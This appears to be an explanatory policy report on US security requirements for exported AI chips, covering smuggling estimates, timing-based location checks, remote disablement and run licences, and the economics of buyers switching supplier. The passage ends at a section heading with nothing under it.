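# How to design AI chip security requirements without driving buyers to other suppliers

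## What the requirements ask for and why buyers might leave

A chip security requirement is a legal or contractual condition that helps show an AI chip is still in a place and with a user that its export licence allows. It requires the chip to carry a feature or its owner to accept a check. Moving a chip anywhere else is diversion, commonly called smuggling. The United States is the main government that wants such requirements. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to include one bill that would impose them, the Chip Security Act, in the annual defence package, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

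A foreign buyer may see the same feature as giving another government some control over its computers. If it then orders from a different supplier, that is buyer flight. The term covers only orders that move because of the security requirement, not because of price, performance or an outright ban.

### The chips and the export controls

An AI accelerator is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which is most of the work in training and running an AI model. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, first designed for 3D scenes in video games. Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates the market. AMD is an American competitor, and Prothom Alo's *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* names Huawei as Nvidia's top competitor in China. Large customers buy the chips inside servers, some the size of a refrigerator. Many of these customers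 are neoclouds, which are cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export controls. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*, the sweeping restrictions on China began in October 2022 and were tightened a year later to cover more chips. The rules bar exports to China of Nvidia's best lines, Blackwell and Rubin. The older H200 can be exported there with a licence from Commerce, which approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

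For years the controls restricted where chips went, with few limits on who used them. A Chinese company could lawfully rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia and log in from Shenzhen. On 19 November 2026, BIS restricted this remote access with a rule summarised in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to equip a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. They also need one to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the US.

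### Why paperwork has not stopped diversion

Until recently, enforcement after the sale relied on documents and inspections. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use them and to take part in inspections, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. Smugglers' usual way around this is to have a shell company or distributor in a third country import the chips legally, relabel them, ship them to China and disappear, as the researcher Erich Grunewald explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

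The largest prosecution so far shows how weak a label is as evidence. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of equipment. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* recounts allegations that on paper the servers went to OBON, a Bangkok company, and that the conspirators used a hair dryer to peel stickers from genuine machines and put them on dummies for compliance officers to find. Officials think the order should have raised questions, since OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data centre space the servers would need. Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is not a red flag. Prosecutors also claim that some inspectors conspired with smugglers, according to GZERO Media.

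*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) is the most complete public estimate of how much computing power has been smuggled into China. The estimate is in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. The paper uses two methods. The first adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and scales up the total to account for undetected cases. This gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of grey-market vendors in China by the volume each one probably handles, which gives a median of about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's total computing power.

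That range is wide mainly because Epoch AI guessed what share of diversion is detected. Its central value was about a quarter, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. An earlier estimate by the think tank CNAS (2025) gave a median of around 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The two estimates are consistent, but Epoch AI modelled its vendor calculation on the CNAS one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

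Nvidia disputes the scale of diversion. Its spokesperson told Tom's Hardware, for *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, that diversion came to less than half of one percent "in recent court cases". That figure leaves out any diversion that has not reached a court. Still, Epoch AI's median estimate of diverted computing power is only about 3% of the world's stock of AI computing power, and the top of its range would be about 7%. The share among exported chips must be higher, since the world stock includes chips that never left the United States. But most buyers subject to a chip security requirement have diverted nothing, and the policy's downsides depend on how they react.

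### Three separate powers over a chip

Much of the disagreement over these requirements comes from treating the ability to locate a chip, see what it computes, and stop it from running as a single power.

All three depend on firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip and controls it. They also depend on attestation, in which a chip proves its identity and shows which firmware it is running by signing a message with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. Large cloud providers already use attestation to assure customers that nobody has tampered with the machines they rent. The key is the weak point. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that if an owner could copy the key to a second chip, that chip could answer in place of the first from another country.

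Location verification means any method of establishing where a chip is. Satellite positioning works badly for this because the signals do not get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. The leading alternative is the timing check, in which a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after a time *t* means the chip is no farther away than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and the division by two accounts for the round trip. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Congestion or an indirect cable route delays the reply, which widens the area where the chip could be. The check gives only a maximum distance from the server, not an address or any information about what the chip is being used for.

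Monitoring what a chip computes requires different mechanisms. O'Gara and colleagues discuss ways for hardware to report how much computing a training run used or how many chips worked together, and they warn that owners will worry about exposing trade secrets. Ordinary maintenance data can also reveal something about that work. Operators routinely record power draw and temperature, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, acknowledges in *The Chip Security Act*, its defence of the bill, that power patterns could reveal a company's training schedule.

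Remote disablement, popularly called a kill switch, lets someone other than the owner halt or slow a chip from a distance. One form is the run licence, a signed permission that expires. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a meter on the chip counts the work done, and when the licensed amount runs out, the chip shuts down or slows down until its operator obtains a new licence. Intel already does something similar for commercial reasons, charging customers to unlock functions of a processor. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) goes further and proposes building the switch into the chip's circuits.

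Two other terms confuse the debate because neither matches just one of the three powers. Geofencing limits what a chip will do outside a set boundary, so it combines location verification with remote disablement. A backdoor is hidden, undocumented access to a system, and it could confer any of the three powers, depending on what its maker hid.

Engineers can build each power without the others. A chip can answer a timing check without giving the checker any way to slow it down, and a chip with an expiring run licence will stop on schedule even if nobody knows which country it is in. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund relies on this separation when it says that location checks show where chips are without interfering with their computations. Nvidia, which has opposed a legal mandate, makes nearly the same distinction in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, rejecting hardwired controls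 but accepting optional software under the user's control.

The word "optional" divides them. An owner cannot decline a feature that the law requires, however harmless its design. Buyers also have some reason to doubt that location reporting and remote deactivation will stay separate. O'Gara and colleagues themselves suggest that reliable location reports could be used for finding chips in forbidden countries "and deactivating them". And because the manufacturer signs the firmware, a buyer who accepts a location check must also trust future updates.

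### Five design choices and two measures

The choices open to whoever drafts a requirement come down mostly to these:

- Timing checks estimate the greatest distance between a chip and a landmark server from the speed of the chip's reply.
- Leaving out remote disablement means that nobody except the owner can stop or slow the chip, whatever a check finds.
- Inspectable code lets a buyer read the software that performs the check and see what it collects and where it sends it.
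- Independent testing puts the chip and its software before examiners who answer neither to the manufacturer nor to the government that wants the check.
- Narrow scope confines the requirement to the most powerful chips, or to the sales where diversion is likeliest.

Two measures help compare the requirements. One is verification value, which is how much a requirement raises the chance that someone notices a diverted chip and how far an outsider can rely on the result. Both parts matter, because software that only the owner runs and reports on might record every time a chip is moved and still not convince anyone who suspects that owner.

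The other is the incentive to leave, or how much reason a design gives a buyer to choose another supplier. It comes from fear of a shutdown, fear of leaks, the cost of compliance and the disruption when a check wrongly flags an honest owner. Whether a buyer acts on it depends on what else is for sale. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates, on production assumptions it calls very aggressive, that Huawei's output will be about 4% of Nvidia's aggregate AI computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei has since said that its next AI chip will be ready three quarters earlier than planned. Few buyers could switch this year, but a buyer with a strong reason to leave can start preparing.

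A requirement may also give buyers a reason to stay. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that a government that cannot tell where chips are will block whole regions, and that blocked regions will look for other suppliers. The November rule supports the first claim, because BIS justified the licences for its five new countries by the risk of diversion. The second claim is a forecast. The argument also assumes that Washington would relax its licensing in return for verified chips, but the exemption in the November rule depends on having a US headquarters.

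### Four groups of buyers

The effect of security requirements on buyers' choices is hardest to isolate among Chinese firms. They cannot lawfully buy Blackwell chips, so a security feature on those chips loses Nvidia no legal sales to them. Several factors limit sales of the chips they may buy. Beijing is reportedly reluctant to see firms buy H200s while its own industry gains ground, China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and US licence conditions slow shipments. By late November 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped selling licensed H200s.

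Cloud providers in third countries, especially in Southeast Asia, have reasons both to resist and to accept monitoring. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data centre capacity, according to an S&P Global figure in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). These tenants may dislike American monitoring software on the servers. But according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the November rule requires a supplier to presume a forbidden use when a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, so an honest cloud provider benefits from having proof that is easy to produce. Nvidia has begun to require its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, at some AI data centres outside the United States.

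Buyers in allied states may still order US chips, and most give little cause for suspicion. A check on their chips is therefore less useful for verification than the same check in a transit country, while every order it drives away hurts the seller and sets back the American aim of having the world build on American hardware. Some risk remains, however, and in August 2026 Taiwanese authorities charged several people over 74 servers, worth roughly $40 million, that had allegedly gone to China.

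Security requirements are partly meant to turn away buyers who plan to divert chips, but on paper those buyers look like everyone else. OBON passed for a Thai startup. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company now under criminal investigation in the United States, belonged to Nvidia's partner programme. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. The gap does not prove that the rest went to China.

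A drop in Southeast Asian orders after a new requirement could therefore mean that legitimate cloud providers had switched to Huawei or that shell companies had stopped buying, and sales figures alone would not show which. It would help more to check whether the missing customers still run data centres, since a cloud provider that had switched to another supplier's chips would, and a shell company would not.

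## Remote disablement and the economics of switching supplier

Simple arithmetic shows when an honest cloud provider has reason to switch. Suppose a company is choosing between American chips that come with a security requirement and another supplier's chips that come with none. It should keep its American order if

*A* > *C* + *pL*

Here *A* is the monetary value of the American chips' advantage over the best alternative, taking into account price, speed, software and delivery date. *C* is the cost of complying with the requirement. *p* is the chance that the manufacturer or a government cuts the buyer off while the chips are in use, and *L* is what the buyer loses if that happens. The best alternative must be a chip that the requirement does not cover, so if an American law applies to the whole industry, neither AMD's nor Nvidia's chips can count as the alternative.

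### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A company is about to buy $1 billion of chips and use them for four years. The chips are worth $250 million more to it than the best alternative, and compliance costs $5 million. If the chance of a cut-off is 2% each year, the chance of avoiding one for all four years is 0.98 to the fourth power, or about 92.2%, so the chance of a cut-off at some point is about 7.8%.

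The loss from a cut-off depends on whether anyone can disable the chips remotely. With remote disablement, a cut-off idles the data centre and costs the company $2 billion in hardware, rent and customers. Without it, the chips keep running, but losing the manufacturer's repairs and software updates costs the company $300 million. The table also includes a second company, for which the American chips are worth only $100 million more than the alternative.

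| Advantage of the US chips | What a cut-off does | Expected loss | Margin for staying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250m | Idles the data centre | $155m | $90m | Stay |
| $250m | Ends support and updates | $23m | $222m | Stay |
| $100m | Idles the data centre | $155m | −$60m | Leave |
| $100m | Ends support and updates | $23m | $72m | Stay |

Remote disablement adds about $132 million to each company's expected loss, 26 times the cost of complying. The seller would have to cut its price by about $60 million to win back the company that leaves.

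Remote disablement also makes the decision depend on a probability that nobody can estimate precisely. If a cut-off would idle the data centre, the company with the $250 million advantage should switch supplier once it puts the yearly chance of a cut-off above about 3.2%. If a cut-off would only end support, that threshold is about 35%. A buyer can be fairly sure that a political risk is below 35%, but it has no good way to tell 2% from 4%.

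Chips lose value as they age, so a cut-off in the fourth year costs less than one in the first, which the example ignores. If the $2 billion loss shrinks by $500 million a year, the expected loss falls from $155 million to $98 million, and the company with the smaller advantage almost breaks even. But a neocloud that would go bankrupt after losing $2 billion could not make up the loss in years without a cut-off, so it would pay more than $155 million to avoid the risk.

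Compliance is probably the smallest cost. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a sceptical analysis of the Chip Security Act by a Washington think tank, estimates that firmware for fast location checks would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A company like Nvidia would spread these costs over all its customers. CSIS also lists audits, incident response and legal coordination but gives no figures for them.

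A company that never diverts chips can still be cut off, because a location check can raise a false alarm and Washington can change its policy towards a whole country. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reported that the November rule grew out of concern about Southeast Asia. The rule also covers Brazil, so a Brazilian cloud provider with a spotless record now faces a licence requirement.

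Buyers may not know how much they could lose, either. Nvidia has not disclosed the penalties for neoclouds that refuse its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A customer must guess whether a failed check would bring a warning, an end to support or something worse. Nvidia could reduce that uncertainty by writing the penalties into its contracts, without changing the chips.

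### Hold-up and the installed chip

In economics, hold-up is a problem that arises when one party to a deal has made an investment it cannot recover. Suppose a supplier builds machinery that can make parts for only one carmaker. Once the machinery is built, the carmaker can demand a discount, and the supplier will accept any price that covers its running costs, even one it would have refused before building. A supplier that expects this will ask for guarantees or decline to build.

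A data centre involves the same kind of investment: buildings, power contracts, and software written for one maker's chips. The chips normally give the seller little hold over the buyer once they are delivered and working, but remote disablement changes that. In the example, whoever controls the switch could demand any concession that costs the buyer less than $2 billion, even one unrelated to smuggling. Without the switch, the limit would be $300 million plus whatever the buyer would lose on future orders.

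*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why governments end up with this kind of power. Global networks tend to develop hubs through which most of the traffic passes. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to gather information (the panopticon effect) or to cut others off (the chokepoint effect). The paper's examples are the internet and the network that banks use to send payment messages, but the distinction fits chips well. A location check gives the United States information. Export licensing already gives it a chokepoint over chips that have not yet shipped, and remote disablement would extend that chokepoint to chips that foreign companies have already paid for and installed.

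Friendly buyers have reason to take the risk of remote disablement seriously. Farrell and Newman describe the American decision in May 2018 to reimpose sanctions on Iran, which European allies protested. Many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, some of which may have had no presence in the United States. But they also find that domestic law limits such power. Washington could make internet companies hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make them shut other states out. American law could similarly limit a power to disable chips, although buyers would have to trust Congress and later presidents to keep the limit.

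An economic model gives the seller a reason for restraint. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) studies a dominant power that threatens to alter its financial and trade relationships to influence other countries. Those countries respond by insulating themselves, which can split the world economy inefficiently. The dominant power can therefore gain by committing to limit its coercion, because this draws countries into its network and preserves its influence.

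Leaving out remote disablement is a commitment of this kind. It is firmer than a promise not to use a switch, which the next administration could quickly break, but it is not permanent. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes how a firmware update could make existing chips require a licence to run, perhaps within a year, if the chips have certain fairly common security features. A buyer could protect itself by refusing updates, but it would then miss security fixes too.

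Buyers can also protect themselves by moving only part of their orders to another supplier. Clayton and colleagues estimate that a dominant power's influence rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply of an input, so countries could gain much of the security they want by diversifying a few key sectors. They estimate that American power rests mainly on financial services, so applying their result to chips is an extension, but the same logic holds in the worked example. Suppose the company with the $250 million advantage moves a fifth of its order, giving up $50 million of that advantage, and keeps its most important work with its current supplier. If that reduces the loss from a shutdown from $2 billion to $1.2 billion, its margin rises from $90 million to about $102 million, so a company that would never leave outright may still move part of its order. If the worst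 a cut-off can do is end support, splitting the order is not worthwhile, because the whole expected loss is only $23 million, less than the $50 million given up.

### How large the advantage is in 2026

Huawei is the most important rival, and its chips have much weaker specifications. According to a September 2026 comparison by Epoch AI, Huawei's flagship for the year, the Ascend 950, can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations per second, while Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion. At a different precision, the Ascend is only about half as fast as Nvidia's four-year-old H100.

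The Ascend's lower price narrows the gap. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for the 950DT, the better version of the Ascend, and about $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar. Matching $1 billion of B300s would take about $3.4 billion of Ascends, not counting the extra electricity and floor space. For a company whose work depends on raw calculation, Nvidia's advantage is many times larger than the $250 million in the example.

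The gap can be much smaller for other companies. When a trained model is writing an answer, the limit is often how fast the chip can read its memory, and Epoch AI's figures put the two chips level on memory speed per dollar. Companies that mainly run finished models therefore have the best reason to consider Huawei. Even for them, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's more mature software to widen the gap in practice. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, described the software around Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicted that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years.

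Supply is a tighter constraint than quality. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Even on the estimates most favourable to Huawei, its chips will provide only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia's. The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Only about 320,000 of Huawei's chips would be 950DTs, a quarter of them using smuggled memory. An order worth $1 billion would take 50,000 950DTs, nearly a sixth of the year's output of that chip. Chinese customers are already waiting for them. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 in one data centre in Inner Mongolia.

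Huawei has sent conflicting messages about foreign sales. In September 2026 Wang Tao, one of its rotating chairmen, said that the company would "offer the world a new option", and The Straits Times cited reports that it was exploring Malaysia and Egypt. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* reported that another rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said Huawei could not meet demand even within China and had no plan for a full international expansion. He said it supplied limited volumes to some countries where demand was particularly strong. A company in Johor that switched to Huawei would swap the risk of an American cut-off for the risk that Huawei serves Chinese customers first.

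Forecasts suggest this will not change soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to stay about four years behind in both performance and output until 2030. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output of computing power could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations also expected Nvidia's per-chip lead to grow, from about five times in 2025 to seventeen times by 2027. Both forecasts use Huawei's published roadmap, so they would miss an unannounced breakthrough.

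The scarcity of alternatives raises *L* as well as *A*, so Washington cannot add whatever controls it likes. If a company loses its Nvidia chips while Huawei has none to spare, its data centre stays idle for longer. Clayton and colleagues similarly argue that, in trade generally, the economies of scale that make a network valuable also make every other relationship a poor substitute, which adds to the dominant power's hold. Buyers who see this are likely to begin with small trial orders from other suppliers and software that runs on more than one maker's chips. Neither would reduce American sales much in 2027, but both would make it easier to switch suppliers later.

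### What a switch adds to a location check

The main argument for run licences is that a location check can find a chip smuggled into Shenzhen but cannot stop it running. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act in the House, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. The Argentine news site Infobae, reporting on Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review, pointed out that the current bill would let the authorities find a diverted chip but not deactivate it.

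Much of the case for run licences goes back to CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which separated verification from enforcement. Verification lets users prove something about their chip to an outsider. Enforcement comes from a run licence (CNAS called it an operating licence) that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. CNAS had in mind owners who acquired a chip in breach of export rules and owners who refuse a legally required check.

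O'Gara and colleagues describe how to make such licences hard to fake. The issuer signs each one with a private key, and the chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that the owner cannot alter. Each new licence carries a higher number than the last, so the owner cannot reuse an old one. A device number ties the licence to a single chip.

Remote disablement does not by itself let the licence issuer verify where a chip is. A shell company in Bangkok could request a licence, receive it by email and forward it to the chip's real user in China. The issuer would know only that someone wanted to keep the chip running. To learn more, it would need a timing check or an inspection, and it could then act on the result by withholding the next licence.

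Remote disablement may indirectly help verification, because an owner who needs a licence renewed has a strong reason to answer the check. Without that pressure, it is hard to tell why a chip has not responded. CSIS notes that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once and that some data centres deliberately have no internet connection. But a rule that disables chips that do not respond would also disable those in the offline data centres, unless their owners carried licences in by hand.

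The authorities can already punish suspected diverters without disabling chips remotely. According to the official timeline in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and later inspected the company on site, and by June 2025 Nvidia had put it on a "no sell" list. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Measures like these can stop future shipments but can't disable chips that have already arrived, so they work well against a distributor that depends on monthly deliveries but badly against a shell company that orders once and disappears.

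If run licences worked, they would also reach that shell company's customers. But CNAS acknowledges that manufacturers do not typically design today's commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. A Chinese laboratory with smuggled chips and state support might well be such an attacker, unlike an ordinary cloud provider in Thailand. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build strong enough protection. Until then, run licences would stop honest owners more reliably than they would stop the smugglers' customers.

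Nvidia objected in an August 2025 post that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. It said that sound security uses several layers of safeguards so that no one flaw can bring down a system, whereas a hacker who gained control of a built-in switch could shut down hardware everywhere. Nvidia said its GPUs are used in MRI machines and air-traffic radar, among other systems. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, and cited the Clipper chip, a US government encryption scheme from the 1990s, as a precedent.

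Some of this criticism doesn't apply to what CNAS proposed. CNAS would require run licences mainly for specialised data centre chips, which leaves out most of the equipment on Nvidia's list, and it rejects secret monitoring and back doors. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in selling chips without conditions. But the objection about a single point of failure holds even for a licence scheme that everyone knows about, because every covered chip depends on whoever issues the licences. Unlike a kill switch, which someone has to use, a run licence expires unless it is renewed, so an attack on the issuer, a budget dispute or a clerical mistake could stop honest owners' chips without anyone having decided to.

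Advocates have a better argument about sales, which extends the case for location checks. CNAS says that export controls have to be far-reaching unless the chips themselves help with enforcement. If run licences allowed Washington to permit sales that it would otherwise ban, many buyers would accept a chip that can be disabled remotely, because they could not get any other American chip. But CNAS also says that once chips carry the mechanisms, the government "need not" use them immediately and could respond quickly to new threats. This creates the hold-up problem for foreign buyers, because Washington could later use the mechanisms for purposes it has not yet named.

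### Owner-held keys, shared control and offline licences

Several designs try to keep some of the benefit of disablement while reducing the buyer's risk.

With owner-held keys, only the owner can disable a chip, much as the owner of a stolen phone can wipe it. Nvidia accepts optional features of this sort. Owner-held keys remove the threat of a foreign shutdown, so the loss from a cut-off in the example falls back to $300 million. They could also make chips less attractive to thieves, but they don't stop owners from diverting chips, which is how the shell company schemes work.

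Under shared control, a buyer's risk of being cut off depends on whether the parties must agree to shut chips down or to keep them running. Suppose three governments each have a 2% chance in a given year of wanting to cut a buyer off, and decide independently. If all three must consent to a shutdown, the yearly chance of one is 8 in a million. If all three must sign each licence renewal, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing, and the chance rises to 5.9%. Allied governments often act together, which would push both figures towards 2%. O'Gara and colleagues list licences from multiple parties as a subject for research, so this is not yet a finished option. A buyer would feel safest if its own government could veto shutdowns, but that government could then protect a company that had diverted chips.

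Offline licences are run licences that the owner loads from a file, without an internet connection. Nobody can stop the chip overnight with a remote command, so the owner of a long licence has time to move its work elsewhere. If that halved the loss from a shutdown to $1 billion, both companies in the example would stay with their supplier, with margins of about $167 million and $17 million. But the issuer can still refuse to renew, and a long licence also gives a smuggler's customer more time. A chip diverted the day after receiving a one-year allowance would run for most of a year. O'Gara and colleagues don't settle how long a licence should last, but they note that smaller allowances mean more frequent renewals. If an expired licence slowed the chip instead of stopping it, both the honest owner's loss and the penalty for diversion would be smaller.

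### What the model leaves out

The model treats the buyer as a company comparing sums of money, but many decisions about computing infrastructure are not based on money alone. Governments sometimes pay more for equipment they control. CSIS points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have walked back or reconsidered purchases of the American F-35 fighter jet. Their reasons included concern about US control through the aircraft's software, but also rising costs and a desire for strategic autonomy, so the cases do not show how much the software alone mattered. They do suggest that close allies, whose real risk of a cut-off is low, may care for its own sake about who can disable their equipment.

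Industrial policy can lead a government to reject American chips whatever their design. Beijing favours Chinese chips at home and, according to The Straits Times, backs a campaign to export Chinese technology. CSIS says that Beijing has used earlier export controls to justify large investments in domestic chipmakers, and predicts that it will present even limited tracking as American overreach. A government promoting its own chips benefits from having a reason to reject American ones, and would probably find another if Congress left remote disablement out of the law entirely.

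Rumours are harder to deal with because no design can refute them. In July 2025, China's regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. CSIS reports that the regulator cited claims from American experts that the chips could track users' locations or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the claims. Buyers cannot rule out a switch by observing that chips work normally, although a single shutdown would prove that one exists. Proposals made in Washington also make such rumours easier to believe. Foster's announcement may already have raised some foreign buyers' estimates of *p*, even for chips without a licensing mechanism.

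## Location checks by signal timing: engineering analysis and tests

Without remote disablement, a requirement depends on how well chip locations can be verified. A timing check can easily show that a chip in a Singapore data centre is not in China, but it may not be able to show this for a chip in Hanoi.

### How a check works

The method is older than the export controls on AI chips. Banks, gambling sites and film services also need to know where their users are, and Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, in *CPV*, designed a test of claimed locations that relies on internet delays. In 2024 IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposed the same approach for chips (IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a think tank). An unsigned design note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, turns the proposal into a procedure and draws on interviews with seven professors. In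 outline, one check goes like this:

1. The computer that hosts the chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark server.
2. The server sends a random number that it has never used before and starts a clock. Nobody could have known the number, so nobody could have prepared the reply.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key. The host computer passes the signature on but cannot produce one itself.
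4. When the signature arrives, the server stops the clock and confirms that the right chip signed.
5. The server repeats the exchange, typically 20 times, and keeps the fastest result, because congestion only ever adds time.
6. Other landmark servers do the same. Each result draws a circle around one server, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where all the circles overlap.

The radius of each circle is *vt*/2, half the round-trip time multiplied by the signal's speed. The earlier calculation used the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives a radius of 150 km for each millisecond of round-trip time. Light travels about a third slower in glass fibre, so the radius is only 100 km per millisecond.

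The speed of light in a vacuum gives a distance limit that physics guarantees, while the speed of light in fibre gives a smaller circle but assumes that the reply travelled through ordinary cable. After some experiments with real delays, IAPS expected that a check using the vacuum speed would often fail to clear chips that were relatively close by, perhaps in more than half of cases.

IAPS illustrated the check with measured delays between data centres. In its example, a Japanese company buys a chip and the nearest landmark server is in Osaka. If the chip is in Tokyo, the average one-way delay is 4.665 milliseconds, which at fibre speed puts it within 933 km of Osaka. IAPS concluded that the chip could not plausibly be in China. This is only just true, since the nearest corner of China, by the Russian and North Korean borders, is about 960 km from Osaka. At vacuum speed the limit grows to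 1,400 km, which takes in parts of north-eastern China, so the same reply would no longer rule out China. A landmark server in Tokyo would solve the problem.

In the other half of the example, the company has resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The average delay is 24.24 milliseconds, and the circle has a radius of 4,848 km. This gives investigators a reason to ask where the chip is, but it does not prove that the chip is in China, because the circle also covers all of Japan.

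Long delays are weak evidence of distance. IAPS found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. Packets also take detours. One that IAPS traced from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 km between cities about 7,500 km apart in a straight line.

The design note tries to correct for such quirks by having the landmark servers time each other. The distances between them are known, so the results show how delay relates to distance in each region. The designers then draw a curve that about 95% of the measured pairs fall under and use it in place of the speed of light. This makes the circles smaller, but about one pair in 20 is farther apart than the curve allows. The check can therefore make a chip look closer than it is, which might clear a diverted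 chip or contradict an honest owner's address. To guard against false accusations, the note proposes flagging a chip only after consistently suspicious readings over hours or days.

### Why Singapore is easy and Hanoi is hard

If a landmark server in Singapore receives a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km if the signal travelled at fibre speed, and within 1,500 km even if it travelled at vacuum speed. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, begins about 2,000 km away, and Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so the chip is not in southern China. The same server can also cover Johor, just across the strait.

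Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border. If a landmark server in the city receives a chip's reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 200 km away at fibre speed, a range that includes part of the Chinese region of Guangxi. The table shows how slow a reply can be and still rule out China when the landmark server is in the same city as the chip. The distances are approximate and leave out small islands in the South China Sea.

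| Chip's location | Nearest part of China | Distance | Slowest useful reply, fibre speed | Slowest useful reply, vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Bangkok | Yunnan | 830 km | 8.3 ms | 5.5 ms |
| Taipei | Fujian coast | 170 km | 1.7 ms | 1.1 ms |
| Hanoi | Guangxi | 140 km | 1.4 ms | 0.9 ms |

Moving the landmark server does not help. A server south of Hanoi is farther from China, but also farther from the chip. By the triangle inequality, the server can be farther from the border than from the chip by at most the chip's distance to the border. So wherever the server is, any delay beyond the bare travel time, including cable detours, queues and the time the chip takes to sign, has to fit into 1.4 milliseconds. Adding servers makes it more likely that one has a fast enough connection, but it doesn't raise the limit.

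The same legal requirement could therefore be easy to meet in Johor but a recurring nuisance in Hanoi, where an honest data centre might fail to clear itself month after month because of its internet provider's cabling. The design note suggests adding landmark servers near such borders, or using antennas that receive authenticated signals from Galileo, the European satellite system. The antennas would need the owner's cooperation, since the signals do not reach the server racks. Both solutions cost money, and the antennas would give a Vietnamese buyer another reason to look at other suppliers.

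### What the tests have measured

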